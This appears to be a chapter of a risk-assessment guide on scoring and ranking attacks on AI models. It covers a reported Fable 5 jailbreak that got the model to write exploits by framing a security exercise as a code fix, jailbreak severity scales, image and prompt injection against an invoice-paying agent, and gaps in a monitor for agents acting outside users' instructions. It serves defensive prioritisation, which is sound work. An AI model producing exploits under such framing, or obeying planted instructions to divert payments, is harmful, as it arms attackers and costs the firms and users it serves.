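The researchers had reportedly got the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that they did this by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code. Anthropic first objected that it had received only "verbal evidence". It later ran its own tests, and came to argue that the behaviour mattered little rather than that it had not occurred.

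Government officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Resilient Cyber, they were concerned that a jailbreak that gets offensive cyber capabilities out of a frontier model is a national security risk if the wrong people use it. On this view, one demonstration matters mainly because it suggests what else an attacker could extract. CNAS notes some independent reason to worry. According to Anthropic's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

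**The company's case.** Anthropic called the finding a potential jailbreak that was narrow, not universal, meaning that it did not allow many kinds of forbidden request. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic also reproduced the demonstrations in tests of weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the openly available Kimi K2.7 and two of Anthropic's other models, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8. If anyone could already get the same result from another model, the jailbreak gave attackers very little.

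Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the US response disproportionate, since an openly available model could find the same vulnerabilities. It admitted knowing few of the specifics. CNAS criticised the government for having no standing procedure to reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and match the response to the risk.

Anthropic compared the demonstrated output with what other models could produce, while the government seems to have been more concerned with what the same bypass might produce next. Weaker models' success on the demonstrated task doesn't resolve that concern, because the task may have been too easy to reveal differences between the models. A better test would give the jailbroken Fable 5 and the other models the same set of harder tasks. Anthropic's case would be strong if they all solved about as many, but if Fable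 5 solved far more, the original demonstration would have understated the risk.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation checked this, and the government lifted the controls. The classifier addressed that one technique, but this did not establish how severe the technique had been.

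### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Anthropic redeployed the model, it said the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, as Quartz (2026) reported. In July it published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had discussed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Glasswing programme. Anthropic proposes scoring each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
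|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many unrelated tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled work and many retries | Little effort, because the model does most of the work |
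| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five bands: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors consider capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise the sum gives a provisional band, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining it with another known weakness makes it worse. The ban on lowering the band guards against a company understating a jailbreak's severity, but it also means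 that nobody can correct a sum that is too high.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In the example, somebody jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. The capability gain would have been large in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same result from the model provides no gain and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

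Capability gain is a sensible measure for a company deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, because blocking a request that any other model would answer protects few people and gets in the way of legitimate users. But it is a poor measure of what a victim loses. A firm that still runs an unpatched server could lose as much to Log4Shell today as it could have in 2021. That firm needs to know the whole loss per successful attack, not just the part added by the model, which is what the model's supplier wants to know.

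The first axis also bears on the Fable 5 dispute. If weaker models can do everything the Amazon technique unlocked, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, the lowest possible score. Anthropic proposed this rule after the dispute, and its own account of the facts would give the jailbreak that score. The rule may still be right, but this is a reason to have someone else apply it. Resilient Cyber makes a similar point about who should own such a scale, comparing it to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores. Gleave, an outside researcher, says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI labs listen to reports but contest their severity.

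The safeguard categories that Anthropic published with the draft complicate its case. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models can do it, but it classes writing exploits as high-risk and intends to block it whether or not other models can do it. The Amazon demonstration reportedly included both. A jailbreak can therefore score CJS-0 even when a safeguard fails to stop something it was meant to stop.

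### Scoring an image jailbreak

The draft was written for cyber jailbreaks and has no special provision for images, so applying it to image attacks extends its intended scope. Its axes mostly still apply, because they concern what the attacker gets and how easily.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds that a model refuses typed requests for help with cyberattacks but complies when the requests are placed in a certain kind of diagram. The model finds flaws that no other available tool can find, and the same trick also gets it to write malware. Anyone who has the diagram can make the attack work on the first attempt.

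| Axis | While only the researcher knows | After someone publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Highest | Highest |
| Ease of weaponisation | Highest | Highest |
| Discoverability | 0 | Highest |

After publication, the jailbreak gets the top score on every axis and is rated CJS-4. Before publication its total score is lower, although assessors might raise the band if the model's supplier did not expect to have a fix soon. Publication does not change what one attacker can do with one success. If a free model with no safeguards could find the same flaws and write the same malware, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 even after publication.

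The scale is of little use for the three systems described earlier. A missed tumour isn't a cyberattack, and Anthropic places fraud outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. If a planted line makes the invoice assistant pay the wrong account, the attacker gains money but no hacking skill. The invoice team needs its own estimate of the harm from diverted payments, though it could use CJS for its jailbreak rows if its assistant could write attack code.

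The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a successor later in 2026, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic was involved. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

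The new framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope add up to severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery add up to likelihood. The diagram jailbreak would score 3 + 3 = 6 for severity whether or not the technique was public. Its likelihood would be 3 + 0 = 3 while the technique was secret and 3 + 3 = 6 once it was public. The framework adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating, but a team that wants only severity can skip that step.

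### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) suits agents better because it considers what the agent may do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and Resilient Cyber still described it as current after Fable 5 returned.

AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. The base score in CVSS 4.0 combines how hard an attack is with how much damage it does. The difficulty depends on where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a user has to do something. The damage is measured as harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the attacked system and in others connected to it.

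An assessor then scores ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. They are:

- autonomy
- access to tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changing identities
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The sum of these scores, F, determines how much of the gap between the base score B and the maximum of 10 the agent closes:

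Uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

The threat multiplier T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown a working exploit, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor M is 1.00 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection, and 0.67 with strong protection.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The attack is complex and the damage small, so the base score is only 2.1. The ten features add up to 6.5, an exploit exists, and there is no effective protection:

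Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The flaw moves from "low" to "high". OWASP advises that when the uplift is much larger than the base score, the team should focus on restricting the agent rather than on the technical flaw. This advice suits planted instructions, because even a firm that rents a closed model can limit what its agent does.

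The result is odd as a measure of harm, though, because the assistant in this example scores "high" even though it uses no tools and only gives inaccurate answers. Its score comes from having a long memory, following natural language and being hard to inspect. If it had full access to powerful tools, the same formula would give it 7.8, still in the "high" band. An assessor should also raise the base score if those tools could move money, but among the ten features, being hard to inspect counts as much as having access to a bank account.

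OWASP warns that the scores give only an order. The step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so averaging the scores or multiplying them by frequency produces a meaningless number. In the table of three systems, a successful attack on the unchecked payment agent causes 800 times the loss of one on the caption writer, a ratio that two scores between 0 and 10 cannot show.

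### How ease of attack gets counted twice

Both scales raise the severity score when an attack is easy. This is a further problem for a team that wants to calculate expected loss, because easy attacks tend to happen more often, and the team has already counted that under frequency.

The threat multiplier (T) in AIVSS raises the score when a working exploit is published, although each successful attack does as much damage as before. OWASP's example has a final score of 7.1. If nobody had shown a working exploit, T would be 0.50, the uplift 2.57 and the final score 4.7, or "medium".

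This can distort a ranking. For example, suppose two attacks each succeed 5% of the time and cause $40,000 of harm per success, but attackers try the easy one 100 times a year and the hard one 10 times.

| | Easy attack | Hard attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct expected loss per year | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10 to 1 |
| Severity raised by one band for ease, each band counting five times the last | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 50 to 1 |
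| The same, then multiplied by an ease score of 3 or 1 | $3,000,000 | $20,000 | 150 to 1 |

The order happens to be right in every row, but the wrong ratios would mislead the team when it compares either attack with a third. A hard attack that costs $500,000 per success, with the same success rate and 10 attempts a year, has an expected annual loss of $250,000 and should rank first. Either inflated calculation would rank it behind the easy attack.

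A score that mixes harm with ease of attack is still a reasonable guide to how urgently a supplier should respond to a new jailbreak, when it doesn't yet know how often the attack will occur. The score causes problems when a team uses it as the severity figure in an expected-loss table, because it doesn't measure harm alone.

### Taking the scores apart

A team can keep the information the scales ask for and move each part to the quantity it affects.

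| Part of the score | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| CJS capability gain | Severity, if the question is what the model adds to an attacker's abilities |
| CJS breadth | Usually frequency, since a broad technique has more uses |
| CJS ease of weaponisation and discoverability | Attacker effort, as a predictor of frequency |
| CVSS measures of how hard the attack is | Attacker effort |
| CVSS measures of damage | Severity |
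| AIVSS autonomy, tools, identities and links to other agents | Severity |
| AIVSS unpredictability | Success rate |
| AIVSS threat multiplier | Frequency |
| AIVSS mitigation factor | Success rate or severity, depending on what the protection does |

The team has to decide how to count some parts of severity. Breadth counts towards severity only if one "success" means a whole campaign across many targets. If the team counts every use separately, the number of attempts already includes breadth. Capability gain also overlaps slightly with the success rate, because Anthropic lowers it when an expert has to pick a few useful outputs out of many bad ones. If a line planted in an agent's memory affects later payments, that lasting effect counts towards severity, unless the team counts each of those payments as a new attempt, in which case it counts towards frequency.

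Software security has been moving towards estimating likelihood and harm separately. Resilient Cyber describes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known flaw within the next 30 days, but not the damage they would do. Resilient Cyber also reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS scores. CISA now uses a decision method based on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

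CNAS's alternative scale for jailbreaks would also need its measures of severity separated from its predictors of frequency. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it holds up in long agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce it. The danger of the content is part of severity, while the number of people who can reproduce the jailbreak helps to predict frequency.

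The invoice team measures severity in dollars. Suppose the assistant obeys a planted line and changes a supplier's bank details. In 70% of cases, the supplier or the bank notices in time, and sorting it out costs $500. In the other 30%, one payment of $40,000 is lost. The severity is 0.7 × $500 + 0.3 × $40,000, or $12,350. If someone publishes a tool that makes the attack ten times as common, the team changes only the frequency. The team would revise the severity if it let the assistant pay larger invoices, even though the attack is the same.

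An attack that is easy to repeat can cause a greater loss per success when many attempts succeed at once. The staff who catch seven out of ten bad changes in a normal week might catch only two out of ten if a script produced a thousand in a day. At that rate the severity would rise to 0.2 × $500 + 0.8 × $40,000, or $32,100. The team should enter this as a separate scenario with its own frequency, because the extra loss comes from overwhelmed staff, and a limit on how many bank details the assistant may change in a day could reduce it.

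## Combining the scores into an order of defences

Once a team has a frequency, a success rate and a severity for each class of attack, it can multiply them to get the expected loss. Many organisations instead use a colour-coded grid, add up points or take a vote, and each method can rank the same attacks differently. Ranking the attacks also doesn't settle the order of defences, because the defence against the attack with the highest expected loss may be expensive and prevent only a little of that loss.

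### Four attacks in one month

The figures below are invented and cover one month at a single service.

| Class | Attempts | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Harmful requests shown as images | 10,000 | 2% | $50 | $10,000 |
| B. Injected images that an agent reads | 100 | 5% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| C. Adversarial perturbations | 10 | 1% | $20,000 | $2,000 |
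| D. Poisoned training data | 0.01 | 50% | $20,000,000 | $100,000 |

The order is A, B, C, D by number of attempts and D, B, A, C by expected loss. The rate for D is about one attempt every eight years, and half of the attempts succeed, so D costs nothing in nearly every month and $20 million in a month when an attempt succeeds.

D's rank depends on how often attackers try it, which nobody can measure well. D ties with B if attackers try once in about 17 years, with A at once in 83 years, and with C at once in 417 years. At 0.0001 attempts a month, or one in 833 years, its expected loss is $1,000 and it ranks last. Three years without an attempt would not settle D's rank because, even with a perfect detector, the rule for zero finds would exclude only rates above about 0.08 a month, which is eight times the figure in the table.

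The order of the other three is more robust, since A's loss would have to grow fivefold to match B's, and C's would have to grow fivefold to match A's. Expected loss is also useful because it is in dollars, so the team can compare it with the price of a defence.

### Colour-coded risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red, and the team deals with red first. To place the four classes, the team needs their successes per month, which are 200 for A, 5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.005 for D.

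| | Under $1,000 per success | $1,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 successes a month | Yellow: A | Red | Red |
| 1 to 20 | Green | Yellow: B | Red |
| Fewer than 1 | Green | Green: C | Yellow: D |

Three of the four classes are yellow, although D's expected loss is ten times A's. This is a general problem with risk matrices. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

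A matrix can also get the order wrong. If D's attempt rate is 0.0001, D is still yellow with an expected loss of $1,000, while C is green with $2,000. Cox proved that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe. For example, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, the matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10 is high on one scale, so it is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.065. One with likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35 is low on both, so it is green, with an expected loss of 0.14. In this example, every green hazard has a higher expected loss than every yellow one. Attacks on AI models fit Cox's pattern well, because nuisances like A are common and disasters like D are rare.

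The first of Cox's other two objections is that assessors who agree on the facts can still choose different cells. A changed bank account on an invoice usually costs $500 to sort out and sometimes costs $40,000, so one assessor may put it in the first column and another in the second. The second objection is that the people who spend the money can't tell from the colours what a defence would achieve. A filter that cuts A from 200 successes a month to 80 saves $6,000, but A stays in the top row and stays yellow.

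Practitioners usually reply that they don't have the numbers for anything better. They use a matrix to sort a long list quickly and to get engineers, lawyers and managers talking about the same risks, and they don't expect to divide a budget according to the colours of its cells. This is a fair reason to use a matrix for a first sort, but a weaker reason to stop there, because someone who can place D in a cell has already estimated its likelihood and cost, and could write both down as ranges.

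A team that wants to keep a grid's simplicity can make each band ten times the last and add the band numbers. The band numbers are then exponents of ten, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the amounts. A has about 10² successes costing about 10² dollars each, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. B gets 1 + 4 = 5, C gets −1 + 4 = 3 and D gets −2 + 7 = 5. B and D tie for first, followed by A and then C, which is close to the right order given four rough guesses. If D's attempt rate is 0.0001, its score falls to 3 and it ties with C.

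### DREAD

DREAD is a scoring system that Microsoft engineers devised in the early 2000s. Its letters stand for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works again), exploitability (how little work it takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily an attacker finds it). In a common version, an assessor scores each factor from 0 to 10 and averages the results. The scores for the four classes are illustrative.

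| | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6.0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.4 |

Attack A ranks first and attack D third. Three of the five scores measure how easy an attack is, so ease counts for 60% of the total. The damage scale also shrinks the differences between losses. One success of D causes 400,000 times the loss of one success of A, but its damage score is only nine points higher, and a one-point lead on discoverability cancels one of those points.

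In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) applied DREAD to language models used by teachers, students and school administrators. They collected fifty kinds of attack from the research literature and other public sources, graded the sophistication of each, and then scored its risk in education. They rated four as critical: token smuggling (disguising forbidden words so that a filter misses them), adversarial prompts, direct injection and multi-step jailbreaks.

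None of the three multimodal attacks that Zahid and colleagues grade is among the four. They rate the attacker's difficulty as low for malicious text that steers a model into generating a misleading image, medium for attacks that exploit the links between input types, and high for adversarial images, which they say need expertise and in-depth knowledge of the model. Adversarial images may already be easier than that for some goals. The method of Zini and colleagues needs few resources and works from the image encoder alone, and if someone published it as a tool, attackers would no longer need most of that expertise.

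DREAD's five criteria do not seem independent of one another for attacks on chatbots, although Zahid and colleagues chose DREAD partly because they believe they are. Posting a working jailbreak online makes it easier to discover, easier to use and often easier to repeat, so one event can raise three of the five scores.

The ranking is still useful to a school with no logs, which would otherwise have to rank fifty attacks by instinct. The school should copy the method rather than the result, because a tutoring assistant that can only chat and an office assistant that can open student records need different damage scores for the same injected image.

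### OWASP's weighted vote

Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications relied on practitioners' votes. The August 2026 edition combines votes with incident counts. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) gives the weights as 75% for the vote and 25% for the incidents. OWASP's own announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents and gives no weights.

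The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. The table covers five of the ten entries and draws mainly on Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the OWASP document at length.

| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the incidents |
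| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Both agree |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | 3 | Both agree |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway computing costs) | 10 | 6 | The vote raised it |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the incidents |

RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) ranks prompt injection twelfth in the incident record. Its author, Rock Lambros, who worked on the list, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 between the vote and the incidents. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the actual agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to moderate.

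Giving the vote 75% of the weight doesn't determine the ranking, which also depends on what is averaged. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's places in the two lists. Prompt injection, first in the vote and twelfth among the incidents, would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. If sensitive information disclosure came second in both lists, it would score 2 and rank first. Prompt injection would stay first only if the vote had more than about 91% of the weight. OWASP presumably averaged scores instead, so that a large enough lead in the vote could outweigh a low place among the incidents. With invented scores out of 100, prompt injection might get 100 from voters and 10 from the incidents, for a total of 77.5, against 70 for a risk that gets 70 from both. A team that copies the weights also has to choose between averaging places and averaging scores, and that choice can change which risk comes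 first.

Each expert's influence on the ranking also depends on how many voted. OWASP credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, while Lambros describes the expert side of the comparison as a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. Both can be true if most contributors helped in ways other than voting. If the 29 votes counted equally and made up the whole 75%, one voter had about as much influence on the ranking as 690 incidents.

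OWASP gave the incidents a small weight so that one noisy year could not overturn the practitioners' judgement. Primeau (2026) explains that OWASP instead ordered its 2025 list for web applications by data, then reserved two of the ten places for risks that its survey highlighted. It reserved them because data describe the past and testing can take years to catch up with a new kind of flaw. Under that rule, prompt injection could have entered the 2026 list only through a reserved place.

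### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database, and the count understates the risk.

That explanation is plausible for typed text. If present defences are keeping losses down, a low count is a reason to keep funding them, but it doesn't show that the next defence will prevent much. To decide that, a team needs to know what losses still occur despite the present defences.

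The explanation also works badly for images and sound. The new edition counts attacks hidden in them as prompt injection, and Invicti describes instructions in images, audio or video as a "mostly undefended" route. If a route has few defences, they can't be the reason it has few incidents. Either attackers seldom use the route, the attacks fail for other reasons, or nobody records them.

RockCyber favours the explanation that the low counts result from how incidents are recorded. Three of the four sources (CVE, GitHub's security advisories and OSV) are catalogues of software flaws, whose entries typically describe a particular flaw in a particular version of a product. When a model obeys a planted sentence, there is no faulty version to list and no patch. If the sentence leads to malicious code running on a server, the catalogue may list a code injection flaw and leave out the model's part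 in it. This explanation has the advantage of accounting for low counts whether or not a team has defences. Another 1,075 incidents, 14% of the collection, had too little detail to classify, and they may not resemble the rest.

The incident record also mixes attacks with accidents. A model can give a confident wrong answer without being attacked, so a team can't use the high count for misinformation to rank classes of attack.

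The categories are also too broad for a multimodal system. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, and that heading covers requests shown as images (A), injected images (B) and most perturbations (C). Poisoned training data (D) ranks fifth. In the invented month, D was first and C last. A team can use the OWASP list to check for risks it has forgotten, but not to choose between reading the words in uploaded pictures and checking payments.

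Lambros himself calls rankings a poor way to allocate money. He would spend first where practitioners' votes match the incident reports, and weight each risk by the team's own exposure. Weighting by exposure is the better advice. Practitioners read about the same incidents, so their votes are not fully independent of the reports, and even complete agreement that a risk is serious doesn't show that an affordable defence would reduce it.

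### Ranking defences by loss avoided per dollar

A team can rank defences by dividing the loss each one avoids by its cost over the same period:

Return = (sum over classes of expected loss × share removed) ÷ cost of the defence

Here are three candidates for the service with the four classes. The costs are monthly and include staff time.

| Defence | What it removes | Loss avoided | Cost | Return |
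|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves payments | 80% of B | $40,000 | $10,000 | 4.0 |
| A filter reads text in images | 60% of A and 30% of B | $6,000 + $15,000 = $21,000 | $7,000 | 3.0 |
| Checks on training data | 30% of D | $30,000 | $20,000 | 1.5 |

Poisoning has the largest expected loss of any class, but data checks, the defence against it, come last. They have the lowest return because they are expensive and would miss 70% of the poisoning. The filter defends against two classes of attack, so its return is higher than it would be from either one alone.

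A narrower rule can cost much less. Suppose the assistant makes 2,000 payments a month and checking each one takes $5 of staff time, which gives the $10,000. If only 200 payments go to a new or changed account, checking just those costs $1,000. Even if that stops only 60% of B instead of 80%, it saves $30 for every dollar spent. The team would do well to look for such savings before debating small differences in a success rate.

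Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that more approval steps are the solution. He told ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour differs on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that teams should instead detect failures quickly and let the system learn from them. His objection is strong for an agent that writes code, where the next action could be almost anything. It is weaker for payments, which are a known type of action and may be impossible to undo even if the system learns from the failure.

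### Defences that overlap

The returns in the table assume that the team has no other defence in place. Once a person approves payments, B's expected loss is down to $10,000, and the filter can save only part of what is left:

(60% × $10,000 + 30% × $10,000) ÷ $7,000 = $9,000 ÷ $7,000 = 1.3

The filter now ranks below data checks, which still return 1.5. The best installation order is therefore payment approval, then data checks, then the filter. Together, the three avoid $79,000 a month, which is less than the $91,000 total of the table's rows.

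The return of 1.3 is based on the assumption that the filter catches the same share of the attacks that get past the approver as of all the others. If it catches only crude images that the approver would have noticed anyway, it saves nothing more on B and its return falls to 0.9, so it costs more than it saves. If it catches the attacks the approver misses, such as tiny print on an otherwise normal invoice, it could remove all the remaining $10,000 and return 2.3. The team can check by running the same hundred test invoices past both defences and counting how many get past each one and how many get past both.

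Data checks' lead over the filter is also narrow. It disappears if there are 0.0086 poisoning attempts a month instead of 0.01, a difference of 14%. Below about 0.0067 a month, or one attempt in 12.5 years, data checks cost more than they save. A team can't know the rate that precisely, so it should treat the two defences as tied on expected loss and choose between them on other grounds.

Under a fixed budget, choosing defences in order of return may not avoid the most losses. A team with $28,000 that follows this order would choose payment approval and then the filter, because it could no longer afford data checks. Together, these avoid $49,000 in losses. The filter and data checks are also affordable and avoid $51,000, but they cost $10,000 more, so they are the better choice only if the team would lose the unspent money. With three candidates, a team can list every affordable combination.

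### How well defences hold when attackers adapt

The shares that the defences remove (80%, 60% and 30%) matter as much as the losses, and a supplier's test on a fixed set of attacks will usually overstate them. In the document tests by Zhang and colleagues, a model that resisted most fixed templates failed almost every time once attackers could adapt.

Retries weaken a filter. Suppose a filter blocks 60% of the pictures that would otherwise work, and a user keeps sending new versions until one works, up to five in all. If each version has the same independent chance of being blocked, the filter stops all five only 0.6⁵, or 8%, of the time. It then avoids about $780 of A's losses instead of $6,000. With payment approval already in place, the filter's return drops from 1.3 to 0.5. Real retries aren't fully independent, since a filter that recognises one version may recognise the next, so the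 actual rate will lie between 8% and 60%. The team can narrow this range by giving testers five attempts at each goal and counting the goals they reach. It can also suspend an account after the second blocked picture, which may be cheaper than improving the filter.

Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, argue that this weakness is typical of defences that work on the model or its inputs. They borrow a formula from telecommunications for the capacity of a noisy channel:

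C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

In their version, C is how much correct information gets through, S is the meaningful signal, N is noise such as an adversarial perturbation, and B is the range of actions and exchanges the system permits. Cleaning up an image raises S/N, but that ratio is inside a logarithm. Raising it from 1 to 3 adds one unit to the logarithm, and adding another requires raising it to 7. A rule about what an agent may do changes B directly. Sun and colleagues conclude that defences of the model bring diminishing returns as attackers adapt, while limits on the surrounding system put a firmer bound on the harm.

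The formula illustrates this argument more than it proves it. Sun and colleagues call it an interpretive abstraction, and its logarithm comes from the analogy with radio channels, not from measurements of attacks. They also scored 15 defences with their own index and found that system-level limits gave stronger and more consistent protection across classes of attack. That supports the conclusion, but a team can't use an index of coverage to get the figures it needs for its own product, such as the 80% or 30%.

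Defences against image attacks have had mixed results in experiments. SecPO is the best counterexample to Sun and colleagues, because it changes the model itself and still stopped the adaptive image attacks in its test, although attackers may later find a method that was not tested. Weaker measures, such as blurring images, have done worse. AWS's image filter has a word limit, and an attacker who knows this can put the instruction at the bottom of the page, past the limit.

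Few of the studies that Jain and colleagues reviewed involve audio, so the team has less evidence to work from. If the model receives only a transcript, the team can start from the percentage it measured for typed text. If the model receives the recording itself, the team has no good basis for a percentage until it has paid someone who fully understands the filter to attack it.

The OWASP document also tells teams to assume that somebody will fool the model and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and permission software, told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening inputs and more on limiting what an agent can reach. He has a commercial interest in that advice, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Software can limit the assistant to one supplier's record at a time, even if an image causes the model to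 request more.

Payment approval is partly such a rule and partly a person's judgement. If the payment system enforces the approval step, an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text in an image. But the attacker can still try to make the invoice look right to the approver, and the 80% measures how often that attempt fails. If attackers learn what the approver looks at, that percentage will fall too.

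### Where blocked attackers go

An attacker who meets a new defence may give up, move to another company or try a different route into the same one. The loss avoided is then smaller than the table suggests:

Net loss avoided = loss avoided in the defended class − extra loss in the classes attackers move to

Suppose payment approval leads the attackers behind half of B's 100 monthly attempts to switch to images containing instructions for the assistant to email out supplier contracts. These attempts succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs $8,000, so they add 50 × 5% × $8,000 = $20,000 a month. The other 50 attempts still aim at payments and cost $5,000 with the approver in place. B's monthly cost therefore falls from $50,000 to $25,000, and payment approval returns 2.5 instead of 4.0. It now ranks below the filter, which returns 3.0.

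The filter catches injected images whatever they ask for, including the new requests for contracts, but an attacker can avoid it by typing the instruction into the document. If everyone the filter blocks in B does that and succeeds as often as before, the filter saves nothing on B, and its return is 0.9, all from A. Attackers can get around a defence that covers only one input or one action by switching to another. The team can make switching actions harder by requiring approval for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new account, changing bank details and sending files to an unknown address. The same approval rule applies whether the instruction arrives as text, an image or sound.

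Whether attackers switch to another method when one is blocked depends on what they want. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun may move to a different chatbot, which does the team no harm. A thief will keep trying as long as some attack is profitable, so after installing the image filter the team should reassess perturbations and video, even if it ranked them low earlier.

Experiments show that there are ways around a defence, but not how many attackers use them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a system prompt protected models against single pictures but had little effect on videos with varied frames, so users who know this can turn their picture into a video.

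A team can measure the switching on its own service. Before it turns on the image filter, it can draw a random sample of videos, recordings and typed documents, count the attacks in each, and repeat the count one month and three months later. If attempts in images fall by 6,000 a month and attempts in video rise from 50 to 2,000, the filter has moved about a third of them. Without the first sample, the 2,000 attempts in video would look like a separate new trend.

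## Keeping rare but severe attacks from being neglected

Poisoned training data (class D) has the largest expected loss of the four classes, but even a careful team could easily leave it undefended. Its rank depends on a guess that one attempt occurs about every eight years. If the true rate is a third lower, the data checks cost more than they save. Teams drop classes like this from their rankings for several reasons, and they can find signs of each in their own records.

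### How severe attacks drop out of a ranking

A team that has no detector for a class of attack records no attempts, so its manager has little reason to pay for a detector. The audio row in the frequency table had this problem. A blank or a zero with no count of items checked beside it is a sign of it.

A system that has a detector can also have such gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable widely released model, describes a monitor that looks for agents acting outside their users' instructions. OpenAI doesn't run it on Chat Completions, one of its programming interfaces, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another interface, some requests have no identifier linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can't connect the parts of an attack spread over many requests. A count of zero from either interface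 is therefore weaker evidence than a count of zero from ChatGPT.

Averages are another cause of neglect. Class D costs $100,000 a month on average, but no month costs that amount. The sign of this problem is an average far from the cost of every incident in its row.

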